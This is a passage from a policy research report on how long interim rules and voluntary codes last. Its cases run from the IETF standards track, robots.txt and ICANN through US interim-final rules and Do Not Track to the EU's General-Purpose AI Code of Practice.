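The IOSCO code for credit rating agencies is the best evidence that interim texts end because of crises rather than reviews. European regulators reported on the code every year from 2006, and the Commission left it in place. After the crash, legislators passed a law in about a year. Its recitals give the agencies' failures as a reason for the law, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone. The reviews were still useful because they showed how few agencies had kept up with the code.

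The other four cases fit less well. The 2006 Act came almost five years after Enron. The 2008 crisis changed the content of IAS 39's successor and probably sped up its first part, but the work had already started. IFRS 17 came from a project that began before the crisis and took another nine years after it. Most of the interim audit standards survived the crisis, even though investors depend on audits to warn them of trouble. Those standards were themselves the result of an earlier scandal, because Congress set up the PCAOB in a hurry after Enron.

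How much a crisis helps rule-making may depend on the obstacle. A crisis moves a subject to the top of the agenda, which helps if the problem is scarce attention or reluctance to regulate. It doesn't settle whether a loan should be valued at cost or at market price, and accountants argued about that for years after 2008. On this view, the EU could regulate rating agencies quickly because IOSCO had already written down most of what the agencies should do.

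Five hand-picked cases can't settle the question, and they aren't five independent trials because the same crisis appears in several of them. The timing could also be due to chance. If a major financial crisis or scandal comes every eight years, a successor adopted at a random moment has a 3 in 8 chance of arriving within three years of the latest one. About two of five successors would therefore do so even if crises had no effect, and the EU regulation and the first part of IFRS 9 were the only two that did. With a five-year window, chance alone would give about three, and the 2006 Act brings the actual count to three.

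The count also depends on the definition of a crisis. Several American banks failed in March 2023, and the PCAOB proposed AS 1000 that month, after a year of work unrelated to the failures.

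## Case histories from internet governance

Two of the four arrangements below had a planned length, unlike the finance texts. The US government meant to give up its control over ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet domain names, by September 2000. In 2018 ICANN adopted emergency privacy rules that could last at most a year. Both lasted years longer than planned.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write internet protocols, publishes most of its standards at a level it designed as a first stage. Robots.txt, the file websites use to tell search engines which pages to avoid, had no official status for its first 28 years.

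### The IETF's ladder

A protocol is a set of rules that lets machines exchange data, as mail servers do when they pass on a message. The IETF publishes its protocols as numbered documents called RFCs. In the document numbered RFC 2026, Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, described three levels that a protocol should climb:

1. A Proposed Standard had a stable design and had been through review, but usually didn't need any working software behind it. Programmers were to treat it as "immature" and keep it out of systems where a failure would cause disruption. It had to stay at this level for at least six months.
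2. A Draft Standard needed at least two independently written programs that worked together. This applied to every feature, and the authors had to remove any feature that failed the test. The minimum stay was four months.
3. An Internet Standard needed significant use and a record of successful operation.

A protocol could reach the top level in under a year. If it stayed at a lower level for two years, the IETF's steering group had to review it then and every year afterward, deciding each time whether to continue the work or retire the document.

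Few protocols advanced along the IETF's standards track. Bradner (2004), in *An Idea for an Alternate IETF Standards Track*, wrote that the process had in effect "shifted one place to the left", with companies building products from Internet-Drafts, the IETF's working papers, which officially expire after six months. According to Bradner, the steering group had begun to review Proposed Standards more strictly because companies were already selling products based on them. Stricter review took longer, so companies in a hurry started from the drafts instead. Once a product sold well, polishing the documents seemed a waste of time.

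In 2011 the IETF merged the top two levels of its standards track. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) reported that the "vast majority" of standards never left the first level and that the compulsory reviews had not taken place. It dropped the reviews because nobody had noticed any ill effects from skipping them. That is a weak argument, since the reviews were when somebody would have looked for ill effects.

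Even this small reform was slow. Participants had agreed by 2003 that the ladder wasn't working, and members put forward proposals in 2003, 2004, 2005, 2006 and 2010 before one succeeded.

Kolkman, Bradner and Turner (2014) conceded in *Characterization of Proposed Standards* that full progression along the standards track was "quite rare" and that most popular IETF protocols remained at the first level, Proposed Standard. They removed the warning about immature specifications and described Proposed Standards as good enough to deploy on the internet. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, because the IETF kept the label and changed what it meant.

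The share of IETF standards at each level can only be estimated roughly. *RFC's that document IETF Standards*, a private index that runs to late 2021, lists 121 documents at Internet Standard, the top level, and 138 at Draft Standard. Proposed Standards, the first level, number in the thousands. They make up 92 per cent of the total if there are 3,000 of them and 94 per cent if there are 4,000, which leaves Internet Standards with 3 or 4 per cent. The index includes documents that newer ones have replaced, and the IETF has promoted a few more since, but the proportions are unlikely to have changed much. The IETF's *About RFCs* page still notes that many standards never progress beyond the first level.

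### Whether the first level was good enough

Kolkman and colleagues didn't see this as a failure. Many Proposed Standards are stable protocols in use across the internet, which they took as proof that people often find an upgrade unnecessary. The entry review had also become much more thorough, with a security review and checks by specialists from other fields. Carpenter (2026), in *Some Anachronisms and Gaps in IETF Standards Process Documents*, argues that the two levels no longer differ in practice and suggests merging them.

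One contributor to a 2022 mailing-list discussion, *The Internet runs on Proposed Standards*, thought that most members can't be bothered with the paperwork. Another pointed out that the requirements for a Proposed Standard range from a fairly cursory look to two working implementations.

The favourable view is mostly right about the protocols that people depend on, because years of heavy use test a protocol harder than a committee can. The texts also improve without being promoted beyond Proposed Standard. TLS, which encrypts web traffic, went from version 1.0 in 1999 to version 1.3 in 2018, and the IETF published every version as a Proposed Standard, so the provisional label lasted much longer than any one version.

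The view is less convincing for protocols that nobody uses. They also stay at the first level, because the reviews that should have retired them never happened, so the label no longer helps anyone tell them from widely used protocols such as TLS.

Promotion also offers users almost no gain, unlike the better standard in the ten-firm example. The protocol gets a number in a second series, but its text stays the same, so even a small amount of paperwork is enough to stop people from seeking promotion. The RFC Editor's *Status Changes* page records that ASCII, the code that represents letters as numbers, became an Internet Standard in January 2015, although its RFC dates from 1969 and users had not needed the promotion.

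*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft rewrite of the IETF's entire standards procedure, keeps both levels of the standards track, Proposed Standard and Internet Standard.

### robots.txt

Web crawlers are programs that visit pages automatically, for example to build a search index. In 1994 some were overloading small servers. Martijn Koster, an engineer who ran one of these servers, suggested that site owners publish a plain text file, robots.txt, listing the parts of the site crawlers should skip. Crawler authors on a mailing list agreed on a format by 30 June that year. Koster wrote in the specification that no standards body backed it and nobody enforced it.

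Martijn Koster wrote up the robots.txt protocol as an Internet-Draft in 1996, but the draft expired in 1997 without becoming a standard. For the next 22 years, programmers relied on his 1994 web page describing the protocol and on whatever the search companies published about their own crawlers.

Because of these gaps, crawlers could interpret the same robots.txt file differently. Suppose a file first forbids the folder /shop/ and then allows /shop/help/. The 1994 text had no "allow" line. A crawler following Koster's 1996 draft would obey the first matching line and skip the help pages, while Google's crawler would obey the longest match and read them. A site owner had to know which rule each crawler followed.

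In July 2019 Google, working with Koster, proposed a formal standard for robots.txt to the IETF. By Google's count, about half a billion websites relied on the file. Koster and three Google employees wrote RFC 9309, which the IETF published in September 2022. It adopted the longest-match rule and specified what a crawler should do if the file is missing or the server fails. It kept the basic format, so a file from 1994 still works.

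The convention therefore counts as absorbed after 28 years. Koster never presented it as temporary, although his 1996 draft shows that he wanted a formal version. That version is a Proposed Standard, which would be provisional under the IETF's original rules.

This case fits the ten-firm model best of those so far. Millions of site owners who have never met use the same file, and none of them gains from a better format until crawlers can read it. But the simpler explanation also works, because the file costs almost nothing, it did its original job, and there was little demand for a replacement. Crawler operators also had some reason to respect it, since site owners could block a crawler that misbehaved. Do Not Track, a later browser signal that asked websites not to track their visitors, had no such threat behind it, and most websites ignored it.

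AI companies have put new pressure on robots.txt by using crawlers to collect training data. A site owner can block a crawler by name, but the standard has no way to allow search indexing while refusing AI training. Mahoney and Thelen call this drift. In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group to write a vocabulary for such preferences, but the group missed its first target of August 2025. By then the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code already incorporated RFC 9309, although compliance with the RFC itself is voluntary.

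### ICANN and the US government

Every domain name depends on the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. In the 1990s the computer scientist Jon Postel coordinated it under a contract with the US government. In June 1998 the government published a plan to hand the work to a new private non-profit organisation. The government hoped to finish the transfer before 2000 and set 30 September 2000 as the latest date, provided that the new organisation was stable by then.

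On 25 November 1998, ICANN signed a memorandum with the US Department of Commerce that listed what it had to do before taking over management of the domain name system. Several tasks were unfinished in 2000, so the two sides extended the memorandum by a year. They extended it again in 2001, 2002 and 2003, replaced it with a similar agreement in 2006, and ended that agreement in 2009. A separate contract, first signed in February 2000, covered the root zone and required ICANN to process each change and the Department to authorise it.

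In June 2005 the US government dropped the plan and announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone. In March 2014 the Commerce Department said it would give up that role, as long as no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Edward Snowden had begun to reveal the extent of American surveillance nine months earlier, and the heads of the main internet organisations, including ICANN and the IETF, had publicly asked for a faster handover. American officials described the decision as the completion of the 1998 plan. The plan and the pressure may both have played a part, but the plan was already 16 years old, so the recent pressure probably explains the timing.

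ICANN's community of companies, engineers, user groups and governments needed two years to agree on new arrangements to replace the US Commerce Department's oversight. Meanwhile, Congress barred the Department from spending money on the handover in two successive budgets. Four American states sued to stop it, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it on 30 September 2016. The Department's contract with ICANN expired that night.

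The US government's arrangement with ICANN was meant to last one year and ten months but lasted 17 years and ten months. It wasn't soft law, so it serves here as a comparison case, like the EU's scanning regulation. It also isn't a good example of blocked votes, at least before 2014, because the government could have ended it by declining to renew it. The problem was that the 1998 condition left the government, which would lose control, to judge whether ICANN was ready.

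Since 2016, groups within ICANN's community have been able to reject its budget and remove its directors. This is a different system of oversight, so the outcome counts as replaced. The daily work hardly changed, because an ICANN affiliate took over the root zone tasks and the staff who did them.

### The Temporary Specification

Until 2018 anyone could look up who had registered a domain name, usually along with their home or office address, phone number and email address. ICANN's contracts required registrars, the companies that sell domain names, to publish all this. Publishing much of it probably became illegal when the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018.

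ICANN normally makes policy by consensus among its member groups, which takes years. Its contracts let the board skip this in an emergency, but the board has to reconfirm its temporary rules every 90 days and can't extend them beyond a year. On 17 May 2018 the board adopted the Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data, which took effect on the same day as the GDPR. (A gTLD is a generic top-level domain such as .com, as opposed to a national one.)

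The one-year limit produced timely recommendations. A team drawn from across the community started work in July 2018 and delivered them in February 2019. The board approved most of them on 15 May 2019, ten days before the Temporary Specification expired.

But the recommendations still had to become detailed contract rules, so ICANN issued an interim policy that required companies to keep following measures consistent with the Temporary Specification. The temporary rules therefore continued to apply after the specification expired on schedule. The team had set 29 February 2020 as the start date for the lasting policy, but ICANN did not publish a draft for comment until 2022 or the final text until February 2024. It then gave companies 18 months to change their systems, and the policy took effect on 21 August 2025.

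The lasting policy kept most of what the public notices:

| Subject | Temporary Specification, 2018 | Lasting policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's name, street and phone number | Hidden unless the owner agrees | The same |
| Owner's country and state or province | Public | The same |
| Way to contact the owner | Web form or address that hides the owner's email | The same |
| Owner's organisation | Public | Public only if the owner agrees |
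| Separate administrative contact | Required | No longer required |
| Requests to see hidden data | "Reasonable access", with no deadline for an answer | Acknowledgement within two business days, answer within 30 days |

ICANN's permanent policy kept much of the Temporary Specification and refined it, partly because ICANN had asked the policy team whether the specification should become permanent as it stood or with modifications. That made the emergency text the team's starting point. The GDPR also left limited room for anything very different, so a team starting from scratch might have hidden much the same data.

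In 2018 ICANN left open the hardest question, which was how police, trademark owners and security researchers should get access to the hidden data. A second team proposed a central system in 2020. ICANN's staff estimated that it might cost as much as $107 million a year to run, and ICANN built a simpler request service instead. It launched the service in November 2023 as a pilot of up to two years and kept it running after that.

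### The five facts for each case

| | Start year | Stated end condition | Planned length | Actual length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed Standard, as RFC 2026 defined it | 1996 | Promotion after proof in use | At least 6 months, with a review after 2 years | 30 years so far | Persisted |
| robots.txt | 1994 | None | None | 28 years 2 months | Absorbed |
| US government's agreements with ICANN (contracts) | 1998 | A stable ICANN, by 30 September 2000 | 1 year 10 months | 17 years 10 months | Persisted, then replaced |
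| Temporary Specification | 2018 | A consensus policy, within a year | 1 year | 7 years 3 months | Persisted, then absorbed |

### Software already in use, and nobody to set a date

Engineers who change an internet protocol have to reach machines that belong to other people, including machines their owners have forgotten, whereas a company that changes its accounting standard has to retrain its own staff. IPv6, the next version of the internet's basic addressing system, has been available since 1995, and the IETF made it a full Internet Standard in 2017, but only about half of Google's users reach its services over IPv6. As in the ten-firm example, each network has to pay for the change itself and must keep supporting the old system while others still use it.

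For the same reason, later texts tend to copy the interim ones. RFC 9309 had to work with half a billion existing files, and registrars had already rebuilt their systems around the Temporary Specification before the final policy was written. A temporary text is harder to depart from once programmers have built it into software. This should make absorption more common on the internet than replacement, though four cases are too few to confirm it.

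The IETF also has no legislature to make its standards mandatory, and no EU-style presumption of conformity rewards those who adopt them. A few large companies can sometimes force a change instead. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. Website owners who hadn't upgraded risked losing visitors. The IETF formally retired both versions in March 2021, after the four companies had made the decision. The ten-firm model predicts that an old code should end this way, with a common date and a quick exit.

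ICANN is in a different position because it can write rules into its contracts with registrars, and legislators had a large part in both of its cases. The GDPR forced it to write the Temporary Specification within weeks, and Congress delayed the end of the American contract. The specification's one-year limit also forced a board decision, which came ten days before the deadline. After May 2019 no comparable deadline remained, because the interim policy had no expiry date, and the lasting policy arrived five and a half years after its target.

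## How often temporary rules end as planned

None of the interim texts from data protection, finance and internet governance simply lapsed. Many voluntary codes do, so these examples may overrepresent the ones that last. Suppose regulators issue ten interim codes every year, of which nine last two years and one lasts thirty. Eventually, 18 short-lived codes and 30 long-lived ones will be in force at any given time. More than 60 per cent of the codes in force will be long-lived, although only 10 per cent of those issued are.

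Writers then make the distortion worse, because they have little reason to write about a code that was replaced after eighteen months. Case histories are therefore good evidence of how a code lasts, but they are almost useless for estimating how many codes last.

Estimating how often temporary rules end as planned requires a list of rules compiled without regard to how they ended. Researchers have made such lists for American regulations. For voluntary codes, the best candidate is a database of AI programmes that records their contents and when they appeared.

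### Interim rules of American agencies

A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. The law lets it skip this for good cause, such as an emergency. Many agencies then issue an interim-final rule, which takes effect at once. They invite comments afterwards and promise a revised, final version.

Asimow (1999), in *Interim-Final Rules*, checked how often interim-final rules are followed by a final version. He counted the interim-final rules published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, during one quarter in each of four years. For the three earlier quarters, he checked what had happened to the rules after three years. He left out rules that expired after a short time, such as one closing a river to boats during a fireworks show.

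| Quarter | Interim-final rules | Made final or dropped within three years | Still interim |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 1989 | 92 | 50 | 42 (46%) |
| July to September 1991 | 90 | 52 | 38 (42%) |
| April to June 1994 | about 139 | about 66 | 73 (52%) |

Overall, agencies had left 48 per cent of the rules in interim form. But many of these were routine aviation orders, such as requirements to inspect a fuel pump more often. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) never gets comments on such orders and doesn't bother to finalise them. They account for 50 of the 73 leftover rules from 1994. If the FAA finalised none of its orders from that quarter, agencies left 23 of the other 89 rules unfinished, or 26 per cent.

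Asimow blames inertia. Once a rule is in force and people are complying with it, busy officials feel no pressure to go back to it. He also looked at about 150 interim-final rules from the last quarter of 1997 and found none in which the agency had committed to a date for dealing with the comments.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules that 52 agencies had published from 2003 to 2010. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), it estimated that agencies had skipped the proposal stage for about 35 per cent of major rules, which typically have an economic effect of $100 million or more a year, and for about 44 per cent of the others.

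The auditors then read 123 of the major rules that had skipped this stage. Agencies had invited comments on 77 of them. By 30 June 2012, they had neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule in 26 of those cases, about a third. One of the 26 rules defined a pre-existing condition for the 2010 health insurance reform and had received 4,627 comments that the agency had not answered. When agencies did respond to comments, they often improved the rule, so they probably missed some improvements by not responding.

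GAO cautions that the 123 rules don't represent all rules. An agency that issued a rule in December 2010 had only 18 months to follow up before GAO's cut-off date, half the time that Asimow allowed, so in some of the 26 cases the agency may just have been slow. But an agency that answered comments on its rule and left the rule unchanged counts as having followed up.

*Interim Final Rules*, by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, reports a much higher figure. Of the 1,392 interim rules since November 1993 that were important enough for White House review, it found no replacement for 852, or 61 per cent. The share ranged from 49 per cent for rules issued under George W. Bush to 88 per cent for those issued under Donald Trump, whose first term was just ending. If agencies were merely slow, they should have replaced a larger share of the rules from the 1990s than of later ones,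 but apart from the Trump rules there was no such trend.

The 61 per cent is probably too high, though. The think tank looked for a later White House review under the same reference number, so it would have missed any replacement too minor for White House review. The lower figures deserve more weight, but even by those, agencies failed to revisit a quarter or a third of their interim rules in the time allowed.

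All three counts concern hard law, because an interim-final rule is as binding as any other. Like interim codes, these rules were written in a hurry with a promise to revisit them. The main difference is that a regulation stays in force even if everyone forgets about it, while a forgotten voluntary code has in effect ended.

### Statutes with an expiry date

Legislators can write an end date into a law. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, calls this a staple of American lawmaking since colonial times. His article combines history and theory with one long case study, so it gives no renewal rate, but it includes examples of laws that expired and laws that were renewed.

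Some temporary laws have lapsed. All the early American riot acts except Connecticut's were temporary, and legislators let them expire after one to three years. Congress let its ten-year ban on certain assault weapons run out in 2004. It renewed the law on independent counsels, the special prosecutors who investigated senior officials, several times before letting it expire.

Other temporary rules were renewed repeatedly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged a great deal for it, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share their losses for three years. By then the market had started to recover. Congress still renewed the scheme in 2005, with less generous terms and a new end date, and again in 2007, 2015 and 2019, so a measure meant to last three years is now 24 years old.

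Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts. Supporters of a temporary law have to pass it again, while supporters of a permanent one need only block its repeal, which is easier. He thinks the overall effect is ambiguous. The need for renewal seems to favour an early end for temporary laws, but legislators may agree to them more readily in the first place and look at them less carefully at renewal.

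An interim code without an end date therefore works like a permanent law, and its opponents have to act to end it.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and predicts that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the underlying permanent policy, not on the merits of the temporary one. The EU's rule on scanning messages fits this prediction well, since without the rule providers would lose their legal basis for scanning.

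### More than 600 AI programmes

Only one of the datasets covers soft law. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University describe their dataset of 634 AI soft-law programmes from around the world, published between 2001 and 2019 and each labelled with up to 107 variables and themes. About 90 per cent of the programmes date from 2017 to 2019, and governments created more than a third of them.

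Most of the programmes are not codes in any strict sense. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same database, lists 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles. The types that a company could most clearly follow or break are standards (60), professional guidelines and codes of conduct (23), and certification schemes (16), which together make up less than a sixth of the total.

Only about 30 per cent of the programmes publicly mention any enforcement or implementation mechanism, such as staff training, a supervisory committee or checks by outsiders. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that organisations will "certainly" abandon a programme if they don't find enforcing it to be in their interest. That is plausible, but a code can last without such a mechanism, as robots.txt did for 28 years before it became a standard.

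The database is much less helpful on how often programmes are updated. Marchant told the Carnegie Council (2021) that soft law can be "adopted and revised on the go", which he considers very important for AI. Neither article gives a figure for how many programmes have been revised, replaced or withdrawn. Such a figure would have meant little, because nearly all of the programmes were under three years old when the collection stopped. In other fields, organisations have often been slow to revise their soft law. The OECD, for example, took almost 33 years to revise its privacy guidelines.

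### Do Not Track

Some codes end without a successor. Do Not Track is the best-known recent example. Researchers proposed it in 2009 as a signal that browsers would send to every website to request that it not track the user. The FTC backed it in 2010. Mozilla and Microsoft built the signal into their browsers in 2011, and Google followed in 2012.

Sending the signal was easy, but websites also needed to know what to do when they received it. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, set up a working group to define this. Advertisers were willing to stop showing targeted adverts to users who sent the signal, while privacy groups wanted them to stop collecting those users' data. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default, and advertisers objected that it would no longer reflect users' choices. Their main trade group withdrew from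 the working group in September 2013. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its specification.

The ten-firm model explains why Do Not Track did not lock websites in. A website that honoured the signal lost advertising income and gained nothing when other websites did the same, so there was never a group of websites that would have been worse off for dropping it.

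One remaining trace of Do Not Track is a California requirement, in force since 2014, that websites collecting personal data disclose how they respond to the signal. This is why many sites still state in their privacy policies that they ignore it. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, appeared in 2020 and has done better because California's privacy rules oblige businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell someone's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about ignoring it.

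### The privacy bodies of around 2000

In the late 1990s, the FTC and Congress were considering an internet privacy law, and American companies set up a series of self-regulatory bodies. Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon followed up on five of them in *Many Failures* (2011), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group.

Data brokers founded the Individual Reference Services Group in 1997 and closed it in 2001, saying a new law had made it unnecessary. According to Gellman and Dixon, that law didn't cover its members. The Privacy Leadership Initiative lasted about two years. The Online Privacy Alliance, founded in 1998, did little after 2001 except keep a website. BBBOnline's privacy programme, which checked companies' practices, settled disputes and awarded a seal, was probably the best run of the five. Several hundred companies joined, but it stopped taking applications in 2007.

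The fifth, the Network Advertising Initiative, was down to two members by 2003 but revived in 2008, when the FTC took an interest in online advertising again. In 2012, the FTC used Google's membership in the initiative as part of a case against the company.

Gellman and Dixon conclude that industry creates self-regulatory bodies when legislation threatens and neglects them once the threat has passed. The dates fit this conclusion. But Gellman and Dixon were arguing against self-regulation and chose their examples accordingly, so their sample is biased toward bodies that died out, the opposite of the usual bias. TRUSTe, a privacy seal from the same years, is still in business as TrustArc.

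### The UK's interim codes

The UK's two interim codes, on terrorist content and on child sexual abuse, came much closer to ending as planned. The government published them on 15 December 2020 and confirmed the same day that Ofcom would be the new regulator. The codes therefore had a named successor body from the start, and Ofcom already had staff and long experience of regulating broadcasters.

Parliament then took almost three years to pass the Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023. The Act gave Ofcom 18 months, until April 2025, to finish its first codes. Ofcom published those on illegal content in December 2024, four months early, and they took effect in March 2025. They are much more specific than the interim texts. For example, they recommend that certain services automatically compare uploaded images with known images of child abuse.

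The interim codes had no end date, so they were not strictly late, but four years is a long time for an interim measure. The Act, which had no deadline, took about two years and ten months of that time. Ofcom's part, which did have a deadline, took 14 months.

### The EU's disinformation code

In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed an EU code of practice on disinformation. The code was voluntary, but the Commission had said it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. In 2020 the Commission found that signatories applied the code unevenly and that it lacked proper measures of success. The signatories rewrote the code under the Commission's guidance and published a much longer version, with 44 commitments and 128 measures, in June 2022.

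The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to deal with the risks they create and allows for codes of conduct to help them do so. In February 2025 the Commission approved the 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation as one of these codes, with effect from 1 July 2025. Platforms can still refuse to sign, but an unexplained refusal can count against them. The independent auditors who check the largest platforms every year now also have to check whether signatories keep their commitments.

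Companies became less willing to make commitments as the EU hardened its disinformation code. Twitter left in 2023. Shortly before the code gained its new status, Google and several other signatories dropped some of their commitments, including all of Google's on fact-checking. The text the EU absorbed was therefore backed by fewer commitments than in 2022.

| | Start year | Stated end condition | Planned length | Actual length | Outcome |
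|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | 2009 | None | None | About 10 years | Abandoned |
| Five US privacy bodies | 1997 to 2000 | None | None | About 2 to 9 years for those that closed | Mostly abandoned; one revived |
| UK interim codes | 2020 | A regulator issues full codes | None | About 4 years | Replaced |
| EU disinformation code | 2018 | None | None | 6 years 9 months as a purely voluntary text | Absorbed |

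### What separates these cases from the persisting ones

Funding a successor body does not ensure that temporary rules end on schedule. The UK codes had such a body in Ofcom, but so did the American audit standards in the PCAOB and the insurance standard IFRS 4 in the IASB. Both boards had staff, a budget and the power to replace the text, yet they took 18 years or more to do it. A funded body may still be necessary, since nobody had the job of writing a binding successor to Do Not Track or to the privacy bodies' rules, and none came.

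A legally binding date helps more, but mainly when it applies to the replacement rather than the temporary rule. The EU put an end date on its scanning rule, but legislators extended the rule when that date came because nothing obliged them to finish the long-term law. The UK Parliament set a deadline for Ofcom's successor codes, and Ofcom met it. ICANN had one year to agree a replacement for its emergency privacy rules and just managed it, then took six more years over the detailed contract rules, which had no binding deadline.

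Having a group of users who rely on a code does little to explain whether its successor comes on time, but it seems to determine whether the code survives if neglected. Auditors had to cite the PCAOB's standards in every report, and half a billion websites used robots.txt, but few companies would have noticed if BBBOnline's rules had disappeared.

With so few cases and three possible factors, almost any set of outcomes would have suggested some pattern. The point about deadlines is the most useful because it is easy to test on new cases. It would be wrong if regulators with a binding deadline for the replacement were regularly years late.

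### How strong a tendency the numbers allow

How often temporary rules become permanent depends heavily on what "permanent" means. In the quarters of 1989 and 1991 that Asimow studied, agencies adopted 182 interim-final rules. Three years later, 80 were still interim, 99 had become final, and agencies had dropped only three. The share that became permanent is 44 per cent if that means the interim version stayed in place, and 98 per cent if it means the rule stayed on the books in any form. But the agencies had always meant these rules to apply indefinitely once revised, so the 98 per cent mostly reflects what they intended.

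Binding interim rules are often left in place, but that is probably not the usual outcome. Only the think tank's count and Asimow's 1994 quarter put the share above half, and aviation orders inflate Asimow's figure.

The rate for voluntary codes could be lower, because a code that nobody follows disappears without anyone having to repeal it. It could also be higher, because industry associations aren't sued for leaving their codes unrevised, while agencies have a legal reason to finish their interim rules. Asimow points out that a court is less likely to strike down a rule if the agency has considered the comments and made it final.

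"Tend to" is therefore too strong for interim codes in general. It is more defensible for codes that people rely on and that nobody has a deadline to replace, though the evidence for that comes mostly from case histories, which are biased towards codes that survived. With fairly little work, someone could get a first real survival rate by checking which of the 99 standards, codes and certification schemes in the AI database are still in use. Even the youngest are now almost seven years old.

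## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Interim codes seem most likely to last when people rely on them and nobody has a deadline for replacing them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice meets both conditions. Since its publication on 10 July 2025, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have relied on it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act allows this only until a formal standard is available, but in October 2026 the European Commission still hadn't asked anybody to write one.

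General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks. The code is less than a year and a half old, so it is too early to know whether it will become permanent.

### A late addition to the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their use and put the heaviest requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The Council of national governments responded to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with a plan to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, once the Commission had worked out the details. The European Parliament preferred separate statutory duties, and neither body suggested a code.

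The idea for the code seems to come from a paper that the French, German and Italian governments circulated in November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act. They objected to "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime, possibly adding European standards later. The negotiators met behind closed doors, so there is no public record of how the idea reached the final text. The result looks like a compromise in which the Act sets binding duties and a voluntary code spells them out.

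Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act states these duties broadly and doesn't specify how many tests are enough or who should run them.

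Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act allow providers to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new versions of the Act, shows that legislators kept this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026.

### Eleven months of drafting

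Legislators required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the AI Act entered into force. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, called for participants on 30 July 2024. It received 427 responses to its first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. It appointed 13 unpaid experts, mostly from computer science and AI governance, to lead working groups and write the text.

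| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters with 12 commitments |

After each draft, participants sent in comments and the experts rewrote the text. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code*, published when the third draft came out, reported that several large companies had said they would not sign the second. The final version was ten weeks late, a small overrun compared with the others in the case histories. The binding date probably helped limit the delay.

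The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The Copyright chapter covers training data, including respect for robots.txt. The third chapter, Safety and Security, is by far the longest and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The Act lists the summary of training data among the topics for a code, but the AI Office kept that one subject for itself. It wrote the template in-house, and every provider has to use it. So the Commission could produce a compulsory text in the same period when it wanted to.

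On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). Those duties took effect the next day.

### Signing, refusing and signing a third of it

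Twenty-six companies signed at the start, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European firms Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

The Act clearly allows companies without systemic-risk models to sign the code without its safety chapter. It has no provision for signing only the safety chapter, as xAI did. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway, so the three chapters are now, in effect, separate codes.

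The European Commission explains in its published answers on the code that companies that do not sign must report what measures they take instead. It expects them to show why those measures are enough, for example through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's. These companies may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. This resembles the "comply or explain" rule in British corporate governance, except that the explanation goes to a regulator, not to shareholders.

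### What should end it

Article 53(4) lets companies rely on the code "until a harmonised standard is published", but it doesn't specify how much of the code one standard would displace. Read literally, a standard that covered only model documentation would stop companies from relying on the code even for copyright, where no standard exists. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that. The next sentence of the article gives companies that follow a standard the presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers, and a judge would probably limit the standard's effect on the code in the same way. Standards could then replace the code one chapter at a time. The Copyright chapter might last longest, since a committee of engineers is poorly suited to settling copyright questions.

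The code also may not have to disappear. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office should encourage the adaptation of codes "in particular in light of emerging standards", so legislators seem to have expected codes and standards to coexist. The code could lose its legal role but remain in use as guidance, as the IOSCO code did after the EU regulated rating agencies.

### Two replacements that begin with the same missing step

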